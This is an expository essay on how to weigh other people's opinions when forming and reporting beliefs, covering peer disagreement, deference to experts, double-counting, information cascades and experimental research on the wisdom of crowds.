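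Their own rule, which they call Upco, replaces two credences p and q with

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the odds formula with even starting odds. For the two doctors it gives 99.9%. In principle, the correct method is to treat the colleague's opinion like any other evidence, by asking how likely the colleague would be to report 96% if the dose were right and how likely if it were wrong. Hardly anyone can do this for every opinion they might hear, so Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a shortcut that gives the same result under simple assumptions about the other person's reliability. Upco also gives the same result whatever order you hear the opinions in, while averaging with each person in turn does not. If your credence is 0.3 and you average with someone at 0.5 and then someone at 0.8, you end up at 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end up at 0.525. According to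 *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions concern objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, and laypeople can sometimes use it to settle disagreements between experts.

Multiplying would give the wrong answer for Ruth's original bridge, though. If she started from even odds and multiplied in all eleven specialists' opinions, she would put the chance of closure at about one in 13 billion. If instead everyone had started from a known closure rate of 10%, the specialists' 10% would count as no evidence and she would stay at 70%. Both results are wrong because she and the specialists have all read the same records, so they have no separate evidence to add up. Their disagreement shows her only that she may have misread the evidence they share. Averaging seems right for Lewis's tree for the same reason. Most real disagreements involve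 a mixture of shared and separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving people less weight when their opinions partly depend on the same things, so that five overlapping opinions might count as three, but they leave open how to work out the overlap in general.

### Where a group's beliefs came from

Tom's opinion raised Ruth's credence only because she knew where he had started. Similarly, how far to trust a group that holds an unusual belief depends partly on where its members started. This issue has come up in the effective altruism movement. Many of its members have unusual opinions, about the dangers of AI for example, and wonder whether to give each other's judgement more weight than anyone else's.

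According to one argument, whether to move towards a group's unusual belief depends on how its members came to hold it. If they began with ordinary opinions and changed their minds after looking into the question, their belief reflects something they learned, and one should move towards it. If they held the unusual opinion from the beginning, perhaps because the group attracts people who already think that way, one should move towards everyone else's view. Someone who has followed the group for years may know which happened when outsiders don't.

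How much someone's credence should change yours can depend on whether you know what theirs was before. In a simple model, half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of ⅓ in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at ½. Alice does research that everyone knows has a 10% chance of justifying a rise of ⅙, a 10% chance of justifying a fall of ⅙ and an 80% chance of justifying no change. Afterwards, her credence is ½. An outsider can't tell whether she is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. She is eight times as likely to be the enthusiast, so the outsider should raise their credence by only a ninth of ⅙, or about 0.02. But a friend who knows that Alice was a sceptic should raise theirs by the full ⅙.

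So it can be reasonable to side with a minority one knows well, even if one doesn't think its members are cleverer than other people. But the members can't discount outsiders' views just because outsiders haven't engaged with the arguments. Outsiders can see that the members have thought about the question for longer, and if they still aren't persuaded, that is some evidence against the belief. A religion's scholars can't dismiss everyone else on those grounds either, though most people haven't studied the arguments for it. The test is also easy to abuse, because people who like a group's conclusions tend to remember reaching them by learning.

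### When the expert clearly knows more

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to average or multiply when the other person is clearly better placed to judge. On the "preemption" view, which Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, an authority's belief replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them. You still have those reasons, but you no longer base your belief on them.

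Raz argues for this from track records. Suppose a specialist answers yes-or-no questions about bridges correctly 90% of the time, Ruth does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In a hundred questions, they will disagree on about 42, and the specialist will be right on about 36 of those. If Ruth sometimes overrules the specialist when she feels strongly, but is no more accurate in those cases than in others, she will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one, so she can match the specialist's record only by accepting every answer.

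Defenders of the "total evidence" view, such as Jennifer Lackey, reply that an expert's opinion is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. They worry that someone who had put aside all their own reasons couldn't object even to an absurd claim. Elga gives an example of such a claim in *Reflection and Disagreement*: he will believe a forecaster who predicts snow, but if she predicts that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she has lost her mind. Lackey suggests deferring except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. But this improves Ruth's record only if she can recognise the specialist's mistakes, in which case she is the better judge of those questions.

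Raz's argument is about which answer to accept, and it is much less convincing about how confident to be. In the example, Ruth and the specialist agree on about 58 questions and are both right on 54 of them, so an answer they agree on is 93% likely to be correct. When they disagree, the specialist's answer is only 86% likely to be correct. Ruth should accept the specialist's answer either way, but her own opinion should affect how confident she is in it. Her opinion would be as useless as Lewis's sundial only if the specialist had already taken into account everything she could contribute.

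The expert's credence can also serve as a guide to one's own without being the last word. Suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and your forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You trust her judgement completely, but you would be foolish to believe 5%. Elga's advice is to believe what she would believe if she had your extra information, X. In his terms, you treat her as a "guru" instead of an expert:

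P(rain | the forecaster's credences are P′) = P′(rain | X)

This is also the sensible part of Lewis's advice about new arguments. If Ruth saw a lorry hit one of the bridge's supports last week, she should ask what the specialists would think if they knew about it.

She may not be sure that the specialists deserve this much trust. Suppose she is 75% confident that they do, and she would adopt their 10% if they do and stay at 70% if they don't. Her credence should then be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 70% = 25%. On this reading, the weight w is her probability that the specialists aren't better judges than she is. This makes her 25% easier to defend than when she seemed to be claiming the authority of several specialists. This reading also implies that preemption is right only when there is no doubt about who the authority is, and Elga thinks such cases are rare.

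### Refusing to move

On a steadfast view, the gap between one's impression and one's all-things-considered credence can be small or zero. Elga describes two versions of this view. On the "extra weight" view, you may favour your own conclusion over a peer's because it is yours. On the "right reasons" view, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, you may favour it if you have judged the evidence correctly. When two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at most one of them has read it properly, and Kelly sees no reason for that person to give way to the other's mistake. If Ruth has read the records correctly, her gap should be small, and if the specialists have, she should adopt their figure because the records support it.

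Elga objects that either view would let people conclude that they are better judges than their peers without finding out who was right. In his example, you and a friend who is equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of them without learning the results. If you could be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could be almost certain that you had the better record. Your only evidence would be a comparison of your friend's answers with your own. Elga thinks it is absurd to reach that conclusion this way, even if you really did judge the races better.

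The argument is strong against the extra weight view. A defender of right reasons can reply, drawing on Weatherson's argument about judgements and the evidence behind them, that someone who reads the evidence correctly has more to go on than a list of who said what. This may be true, but it gives Ruth no way to find out whether she read the evidence correctly. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, from a debate about peer disagreement, describes a related problem. On steadfast views, other people can't veto how things seem to you, but defenders of these views often end up claiming that they have private evidence or that their opponents are systematically misled, which would mean the opponents were never really peers.

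Elga's "equal weight" view doesn't always require you to average your answer with that of someone who disagrees. It says that your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right in a disagreement of that sort. If you and a friend each work out what one person owes on a shared restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280, you needn't settle on the average of $154, because you would have said beforehand that if one of you came up with a ridiculous answer, the other was probably right.

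The same clause limits how far people must move in many political and moral disputes. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so even when she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. One might object that Ann should set aside all of these issues. Elga replies that she would then have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. Even if he is right, his view requires the least movement where people disagree most deeply, and Beth can use the same reasoning to ignore Ann. Elga still thinks most people should defer a good deal more than they do.

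### One vote in a hundred

Elga worried that if you had 99 peers, your own thinking would count for so little that you might as well send out a questionnaire. He accepts this result. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer to a sum, and you get a different one, you should be extremely confident that they are right. This is because, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed, a large majority of a group is almost certain to be right if the group's members judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right.

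Elga softens this by pointing out that people have fewer peers than they think (Ann, for example, doesn't count Beth as one), and that the peers they do have tend to agree with them. The independence condition probably matters more, since peers with the same training may all make the same mistake.

### Whether conciliationists should abandon conciliationism

As Weatherson points out, the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and many able philosophers reject it. Conciliationists should therefore become less confident in conciliationism itself.

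Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, illustrates the difficulty with Connie, a philosopher who is 99% confident in conciliationism until she meets Steadman, an equally good philosopher who is just as confident in the steadfast view. She gives both opinions equal weight and drops to about 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored Steadman and stayed at 99%, so she averages the two figures and goes up to 75%. Conciliationism now seems likely again, so she goes down to 62%, and so on. Matt Weiner showed that the process can settle at about two thirds. Christensen still finds the result odd, because the more probable Connie thinks conciliationism is, the more reason she has to doubt it.

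A more serious charge against conciliationism is that it is inconsistent. Suppose it requires Connie to lower her credence in some other philosophical theory from 0.9 to 0.52 because others disagree with her. Disagreement about conciliationism also requires her to doubt conciliationism itself, and that doubt seems to require her to move her credence in the other theory part of the way back towards 0.9. She can't hold both credences at once. The problem would remain even if every philosopher accepted conciliationism, because its requirements would still conflict in the possible case where they disagreed.

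Lewis offers two replies, which he calls incomplete. First, his critics may only mean that people are entitled to stand firm, not that doing so would make them more accurate. But he acknowledges that a modest person should also be modest about whether accuracy is what matters. Second, many theories run into trouble when they apply to themselves, including theories about how to act under moral uncertainty and milder forms of conciliationism. The main view that avoids this problem is that you should ignore disagreement completely, which would mean still believing that rubbish is collected on Thursday when all your neighbours have put their bins out on Tuesday. Lewis therefore exempts modesty from its own advice, as Elga also did in a later paper, on the grounds that a consistent method can't recommend against itself.

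Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, rejects the exemption. If people should doubt their philosophical conclusions because philosophers are so often wrong, they should also doubt the conclusion that they should be modest. Christensen proposes instead that people can keep forming beliefs modestly while doubting that doing so is rational. Philosophers call this akrasia, and many think it is always irrational.

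In the example, a student named Modini considers Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. She is 95% confident in taking both, but lowers this to 75% when she learns that over 20% of decision theorists favour taking one. Then some senior students, who know more philosophy than she does, persuade her that beliefs are rational only if they are "authentic", meaning that a person's own fallibility has no influence on them. She defers to them about rationality but keeps her credence at 75%, which is irrational by the standard she now accepts.

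Modini could say that she would rather be accurate than rational. Christensen once defended akrasia this way, but now thinks the defence isn't general enough, because philosophers also disagree about what makes a credence accurate. If inaccuracy is the square of the credence's distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false), then someone with a credence of 0.75 should expect 0.75 to be more accurate than 0.95. But if inaccuracy is the plain distance, the expected error is 0.375 for 0.75 and only 0.275 for 0.95. If the senior students persuaded Modini to use the plain distance, she would have to expect her modest credence to be the less accurate one.

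Christensen's new defence is simpler. Someone who learns that a lack of oxygen made their calculation irrational should change their mind because they also learn that the answer is probably wrong. Modini has no reason to change her credence when she learns that it is inauthentic, because she learns nothing about how many boxes to take.

This seems right about Modini, but her case makes the argument easier because her seniors' theory has so little to do with evidence. Kelly's theory is a more realistic rival. On his view, a credence is irrational when it doesn't fit the evidence. A conciliationist who came to accept this view and heard that her compromise was irrational would therefore have learned something relevant to the question, and Christensen's defence doesn't clearly cover her case.

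Barnett's proposal that philosophers hold views without believing them answers part of the objection. Christensen agrees that a philosopher who has lost confidence in a view can still advocate it and think of it as their own. So Connie can keep defending conciliationism as her independent impression, even if her all-things-considered credence in it is below one half. But the proposal doesn't settle how much she should revise her credence the next time somebody disagrees with her.

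## Which belief to report, and how double-counting arises

If Ruth has weighed the specialists properly, 25% is her best estimate of the chance that the bridge will close, but it can still be the wrong number to give other people. Suppose a councillor who has read the specialists' report asks her opinion. He trusts her as much as she trusts herself, so he gives her figure a weight of ¼ and the specialists' 10% a weight of ¾. If she tells him 70%, the figure from her own reading of the records, he arrives at 25%, as she did. If she tells him 25%, he arrives at about 14%. She has already discounted her own reading, and he discounts it again, so it gets a weight of 1/16 instead of ¼.

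He could undo her adjustment if he knew how she had made it. But someone with an impression of 40% who gave it a weight of ½ would also have arrived at 25%, so he can't work out her impression from that number alone.

### One and a half helpings of Adam

Double-counting means giving one person's judgement extra weight because other people's reported opinions also contain it. Lewis shows how it happens by adding a third person to the disagreement about the oak tree. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice splits the difference and moves to 0.6, but Adam stays where he is. Then Charlie, who is as good at identifying trees as they are, looks at the tree and gets 0.4. The average of the three impressions is

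(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.53

But Charlie hears 0.8 from Adam and 0.6 from Beatrice, so he calculates

(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

Adam's opinion has half the weight in Beatrice's 0.6, so Charlie has used what Lewis calls "one-and-a-half helpings" of Adam's opinion and only half a helping of Beatrice's own.

The error gets worse as more people join. Suppose seven more people look at the tree one by one. Each forms an impression of 0.4, then averages it with all the figures they have heard. They all end up at 0.6. Nine of the ten people first thought the tree was probably not an oak, and the average of all ten impressions is 0.44, but a visitor who asks them will not hear a figure below 0.6.

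The error in this story comes from mistaking adjusted figures for independent impressions, not from deferring too much. Beatrice gives Adam the weight a peer deserves, and the others try to do the same. But they treat each other's adjusted figures as new opinions, which benefits Adam because he refused to adjust.

Barnett makes the same point with two doctors in *Six Roles for Inclination*. Ash and Violet, the logicians, also study medicine and are equally good at diagnosis. When they disagree, Violet always sticks to her diagnosis and Ash always suspends judgement. Suppose they see the same patient, and Ash first concludes p and Violet concludes not-p. After they talk, Ash is undecided and Violet still believes not-p. If the patient reasons that one good doctor has no opinion and the other says not-p, not-p will look like the better guess. But the doctors' initial impressions together favour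 neither diagnosis, and Ash is undecided only because Violet disagreed, so the patient has counted Violet's opinion twice.

Even philosophers who think Ash should have stood firm can accept this. The disagreement is about how Ash should treat Violet's opinion when Ash has the same evidence, whereas the patient has no medical evidence and can only weigh the doctors' opinions. Barnett adds that the patient should consider how reliable each doctor is and how often the doctors make the same mistakes, rather than simply averaging their impressions.

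### Information cascades

People often reveal only what they have decided to do, so much of what they know may never reach anyone else. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of this in 1992, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one the same year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed.

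Suppose surgeons decide one after another whether to adopt a new operation, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has run a small private trial, and such trials are right two times in three. Each surgeon can see what earlier surgeons chose but not their trial results.

Amy decides first. Her trial was favourable, so she is 67% confident in the new operation and adopts it. Bob can tell from her choice what her trial showed. If his own trial was also favourable, he is 80% confident and adopts the operation too. If it was unfavourable, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

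Carol sees that both of them adopted it. She knows that Amy's trial was favourable and that Bob's probably was, although he may have tossed a coin. The chance of two adoptions is 5/9 if the new operation is better and 2/9 if it is worse, so the odds are 5:2 in its favour, or 71%. An unfavourable trial of her own would halve the odds to 5:4. The new operation would still be more likely to be better, at 56%, so she adopts it whatever her trial showed.

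Carol is in an information cascade, a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from Carol's choice because she would have made it whatever her private information was. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. The hundredth surgeon sees 99 colleagues using the new operation, but their choices together are weaker evidence than two favourable trials.

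The first two surgeons make the same choice 78% of the time, and this settles the matter for everyone else. If they make different choices, the third surgeon starts afresh. When each trial is right with probability p, the chance that the profession eventually settles on the better operation is

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

which for p = ⅔ is 5/7, or about 71%. A surgeon who ignored everyone else would be right 67% of the time, so the chance to watch the others is worth very little. If a hundred surgeons published their trial results instead, the majority of the results would point to the better operation more than 99.9% of the time.

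The outcome also depends a lot on luck. If the first two trials are favourable and the next two are unfavourable, everyone adopts the operation, but if the same four results come in the opposite order, everyone rejects it. No surgeon has made a mistake in either case. Each does the best they can for their own patients, but doing so hides a result that would have helped later surgeons.

Better information can make the outcome worse. If everyone knows that Amy's trial was slightly more accurate than the others, Bob will follow her even if his own result contradicts hers, and the whole profession will rely on a single trial. So it can help for the most respected people to speak last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority. Bikhchandani and colleagues write that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still use a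 similar order.

Stubbornness can be useful, though. Slightly overconfident surgeons would trust their own trial instead of tossing a coin when their evidence was evenly balanced. If all surgeons did this, the profession would settle on the better operation 80% of the time. Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. If one surgeon published an unfavourable trial, the odds would fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next surgeon with an unfavourable result would reject the operation.

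In this strict sense, a cascade usually requires people to choose among a few options. If the surgeons announced exact probabilities, each figure would go up or down with the latest trial, and the last would reflect every trial so far. Listeners could then adopt the last figure and ignore the rest. They would go wrong only if they treated the figures as separate opinions, as Charlie did.

### Whether people really defer too much

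Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997. Each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns. They then took turns predicting which urn it came from, and earned money if they were right. A cascade formed in most rounds where the early predictions leaned one way. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated the experiment and also reported substantial cascades in a version that rewarded people for conforming. But *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) found in a separate experiment that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did.

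Larger datasets support Huck and Oechssler. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, whereas a rational player would do so at any odds above 1:1. In the working-paper version, Weizsäcker calculated that when it was best to follow others, players earned only 53% of what they could have, hardly more than they would have by choosing at random.

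Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that this was too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the players what it was. Using the true values and 30,683 decisions, most of which Weizsäcker had also used, they found a smaller bias. Players went against their signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal. On either estimate, the typical player in Carol's position, with a 56% chance that her own trial was misleading, would have trusted it anyway, and Dan would have learned something from her choice.

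People treat advice in much the same way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. Participants moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser was neutral. When the description suggested that the advice was good, they moved 48% of the way, so they still gave their own estimate slightly more weight. The experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found the same bias towards one's own judgement with every type of adviser, even though participants received feedback after each trial.

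These studies give little support to the worry that people defer too readily. The main exception is people who know more than those around them. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some participants signals that were right 86% of the time and let them see the guesses of players whose signals were right only 67% of the time. The well-informed participants should always have trusted their own signal, because even a long run of identical guesses reflected at most two of the weaker signals. But when the guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average well-informed participant went with the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guesses. Participants with weak signals made the opposite mistake and trusted their own signals too much. *Do We Follow Private Information when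 We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer 2012), an earlier study of the same kind, found that naive herding cost people much more than excessive trust in their own signals.

These are urn games with nobody's reputation at stake, but they suggest that the people most likely to defer too much are those whose impressions would be most useful to others. Double-counting would remain a problem even if everyone deferred by the right amount, as Beatrice did.

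### What each remedy asks of the listener

Ruth can report her impression, which leaves the councillor to do the weighing. He then has to find out what the specialists think, how reliable they and Ruth are, and how much of their evidence is the same. Hearing impressions keeps him from double-counting opinions, but he may still double-count starting assumptions the speakers share. Combining Ruth's and Tom's estimates for the footbridge, for example, required dividing out the closure rate they had both started from.

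In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Salamon and Rayhawk recommend reporting a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what someone observed if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In their example, Jane and James think there is a 20% chance that a coin is unfair, in which case it comes up heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times. Jane gets five heads and becomes 65% confident that it is unfair, while James gets four heads and a tail and becomes 39% confident. Jane can report that her flips were 7½ times as likely with an unfair coin as with a fair one, and James that his were 2½ times as likely. They multiply the two ratios to get about 19, apply that to the starting odds of 1:4, and conclude that there is an 83% chance the coin is unfair. If they shared only their individual conclusions, they might be tempted to average them.

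Likelihood ratios also remove an ambiguity from ordinary conversation. A friend who says that Jack is fairly clever but not exceptional may have seen him struggle with something hard, or she may hardly know him and assume he is like most people. Someone who thinks Jack is brilliant should become less confident in the first case, but more confident in the second if the little the friend has seen of him was impressive.

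The listener has to supply the starting odds and be sure that the ratios are independent. Salamon and Rayhawk warn that people who multiply overlapping evidence may talk each other into unjustifiably extreme beliefs. This rules out the method for Ruth's original bridge, because she and the specialists all used the same records. The overlap can be harder to spot. In the discussion of *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a worked example about minimum wages multiplies ratios for a theoretical argument, an empirical paper and a survey of economists. But the economists knew the theory, and perhaps the paper, when they answered the survey. It is also hard to tell whether one's ratios are accurate. Forecasters can check how many of the events they called 70% likely happened, but there is no similar way to check whether a survey result was really five times as likely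 if the claim was true as if it was false.

Ruth could instead report both numbers, 70% from her own reading and 25% all things considered. This is easiest for the listener, who only has to remember which is which. The councillor can combine the 70% with the specialists' report, and can see from the 25% how far she trusts her own judgment against theirs. But people who repeat what she said will tend to drop one of the numbers, and perhaps the label too.

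Finally, she could give only her 25% and say whom she deferred to. The listener then has to remove the specialists' influence from her figure before counting them separately. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested how well people do this subtraction. They gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of that number and all the earlier participants' private numbers. Everyone could see the earlier answers and knew who had seen what. When people answered one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the last answer, and 75% did so.

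In another version, four people answered at once in each round. Each of the four answers in the second round should include all the numbers from the first, so anyone in the third round who adds up those answers counts every first-round number four times. To correct for this, they must subtract the first-round total three times. Only about a third of the participants in the third round subtracted anything, and far fewer did in later rounds. The answers became so extreme that people would have earned more on average by ignoring everyone else. Two participants worked out the correct formula for the sixth round, which involves multiplying the first four answers by 81, but they did badly using it because it only works if everyone before them has also got it right.

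Saying whom one defers to is therefore most useful when the listener doesn't need to subtract anything. If Ruth's neighbour says he hasn't looked at the records and is just going by the specialists, a listener can leave him out of the count.

### Which number to give whom

A listener who is collecting several opinions needs the speaker's independent impression, while one who will act on this speaker's word alone needs the all-things-considered credence. If the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do, or expects the answer to be passed on, it is best to give both numbers and label them.

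Suppose Ruth's neighbour has a house worth $400,000 that would lose half its value if the bridge closed. Someone offers him $300,000 for it. He asks Ruth how likely the bridge is to close and doesn't plan to ask anyone else. If she reports her independent impression of 70%, he will value the house at $260,000 and accept. But at her all-things-considered credence of 25%, the house is worth $350,000, so her answer will have led him to sell for $50,000 too little. Her impression would have been useful to someone who was going to weigh it against the specialists' opinions, but the neighbour won't do that, so she has to do it for him.

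The same listener may need your independent impression at one time and your all-things-considered belief at another. Barnett suggests that patients who tell a second doctor what the first one said should ask for an independent assessment, because that is the point of a second opinion. But if a patient has heard both assessments and asks the second doctor what to do, the doctor should take everything into account, including the first doctor's diagnosis.

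Lewis thinks that the impression is usually more helpful to make public and that the all-things-considered belief is mostly for private use. This is good advice for researchers writing for other researchers. A newspaper's readers are more like the neighbour. If they see only that a retired engineer gives the bridge a 70% chance of closing, many will take it as a warning to sell. Ruth would do better to tell the reporter that she gets 70% from the records, that eleven of the twelve specialists say about 10%, and that she would bet at 25%.

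## Whether groups do better when members set each other's opinions aside

A group that votes or averages its members' estimates is in the same position as the councillor collecting opinions about the bridge. If members have already adjusted their answers in response to each other's, the group will count some people's judgement more than once. But people who compare answers also correct some of their mistakes, and a group that stops them from doing so loses those corrections.

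### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of jurors, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, and the majority decides. Each juror is right with probability p. Their votes are independent, which means that knowing whether some jurors are right tells you nothing about whether another one is. The probability that the majority is right is then

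P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. If p is above ½, this probability rises as the jury grows and approaches 1. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 3 is right 65% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if 100 of those 101 jurors copy the remaining one, the jury is right only 60% of the time.

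If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse. When each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 independent jurors is right only 2% of the time.

### Ash's vote

The theorem implies that a group can be more reliable than its best member. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett uses this to argue that Ash should vote for her own answer to the logic puzzle, p, even though she thinks Violet's answer, not-p, is probably correct. The team has five players and scores a point when the majority is right. Violet is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

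If all five vote for their own answers, the team scores when Violet and at least two others are right, or when Violet is wrong and at least three others are right:

0.9 × 0.949 + 0.1 × 0.738 = 0.928

If everyone copies Violet, the team is right only 90% of the time. So it seems that Ash should vote for p.

But Ash controls only her own vote. If she alone copies Violet, then Violet in effect has two votes, and the team scores when Violet and at least one of the other three are right, or when Violet is wrong and all three are right:

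0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.422 = 0.928

Before rounding, both totals are exactly 0.928125. With Barnett's numbers, it makes no difference whether Ash votes for her own answer or Violet's.

This is because Ash's vote matters only when the other four are tied, with Violet and one ordinary player on one side and two ordinary players on the other. If Ash sides with the two, three ordinary players have got p, while Violet and one ordinary player have got not-p. Let o be the odds that an ordinary player is right (3 to 1, or 3) and v the odds that Violet is right (9 to 1, or 9). If p and not-p were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of p are now

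o³ / (v × o) = o² / v

Ash's own vote therefore helps only if v is less than o². Here both are 9, because two independent players who are each right 75% of the time are, when they agree, as reliable as one player who is right 90% of the time. The same condition holds for any odd-sized team of more than one, as long as the other players vote for their own answers. If the ordinary players were right only 60% of the time, Ash should copy anyone who is right more than 69% of the time.

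| How often Violet is right | All vote their own answers | Only Ash copies Violet | All copy Violet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 85% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 95.6% | 95% |

Barnett's point does hold if Violet is right 85% of the time. When Ash sees that Violet disagrees with her, she should think there is a 65% chance that Violet is right. But if the other four members' votes are tied, there is a 61% chance that p is true. Ash should therefore bet on not-p but vote for p.

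If Violet is right 95% of the time, Ash should copy her, but only if nobody else does. A second copier would give Violet three of the five votes, and the other two players could never outvote her. If she is right 90% of the time, one copier does no harm, but a second lowers the team's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Since Ash may not know who else has peeked, "vote for your own answer" is still a good rule for Barnett's team.

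These figures all assume that members' errors are independent. Barnett points out that Ash should copy Violet if Violet goes wrong only on advanced problems that Ash can't solve either. For example, suppose that one problem in ten is so hard that the whole team gets it wrong. Violet solves all the others, and her teammates each solve five in six of them. Violet is still right 90% of the time and her teammates 75%, but a team that votes its own answers is now right only 88.5% of the time. Her teammates would do better to copy her, because they are wrong whenever she is and occasionally outvote her when she is right.

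### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Groups that estimate a number usually average their members' guesses instead of voting. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets. One person guesses 80 and another guesses 130, so their average is 105, which is off by 5. If they see each other's guesses and the first person moves to 95 and the second to 125, both are closer to the truth, but their average worsens to 110. If the first moves to 85 and the second to 110, both are again closer, and their average improves to 97.5. Both people's guesses improve in each case, but their average improves only when the worse guesser moves further.

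The general rule is that, for any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

For the first guesses, this gives 25 = 650 − 625. For 95 and 125, it gives 100 = 325 − 225. The average squared error of the individual guesses has halved, but the guesses are so much closer together that their errors cancel out less.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. The site recorded whether people had looked at the page of other people's forecasts before making their own. Individually, those who had looked were more accurate on average. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts separately, the group that hadn't looked had the more accurate average for 59% of the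 2,127 earnings announcements they compared.

People may be more likely to look at others' forecasts when they have little information of their own, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the company. The site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people until they had made their own. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, the blind average would do at least this well by chance about one time in forty.

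The blind forecasters could then see the page and revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of their blind forecasts beat the average of their revised ones ten times and lost twice, but the total errors of the two averages were about the same. Nine of the ten wins were by half a cent per share or less, while one of the losses, on Gilead Sciences, was by almost three cents.

The experiments convinced the company, which since November 2015 has hidden other people's forecasts until users submit their own. Its users' average forecast was more accurate than the Wall Street analysts' average 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the change, though other things may also have changed. Even the blind forecasters could see the Wall Street average, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding other users' opinions, not of ignoring everyone's.

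*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who were split into groups of 12. The students estimated the answer to each question five times and earned money for accuracy. One question was how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006 (the answer is 198). Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

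When the students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error hardly changed. The experiment showed only that the groups failed to improve, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that social influence makes groups less accurate. Since the variance fell and the group's error didn't rise, the individual estimates must have improved on average. The danger was to anyone relying on the group for advice, because twelve similar answers look like strong evidence, and the correct answer was now more often near the edge of their range or outside it.

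In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) argues that this experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement. The dissertation includes a larger experiment, first published with colleagues in 2017, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food. Some of them were in networks of 40, where each person answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own.

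In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's mean by 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. The estimates moved closer together, as they had in Zurich, but the people furthest from the truth moved the most, partly because they were also further from their neighbours' average. Even among people equally far from that average, the less accurate tended to move more.

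In other networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else. These groups became more accurate when that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and less accurate when it was on the opposite side.

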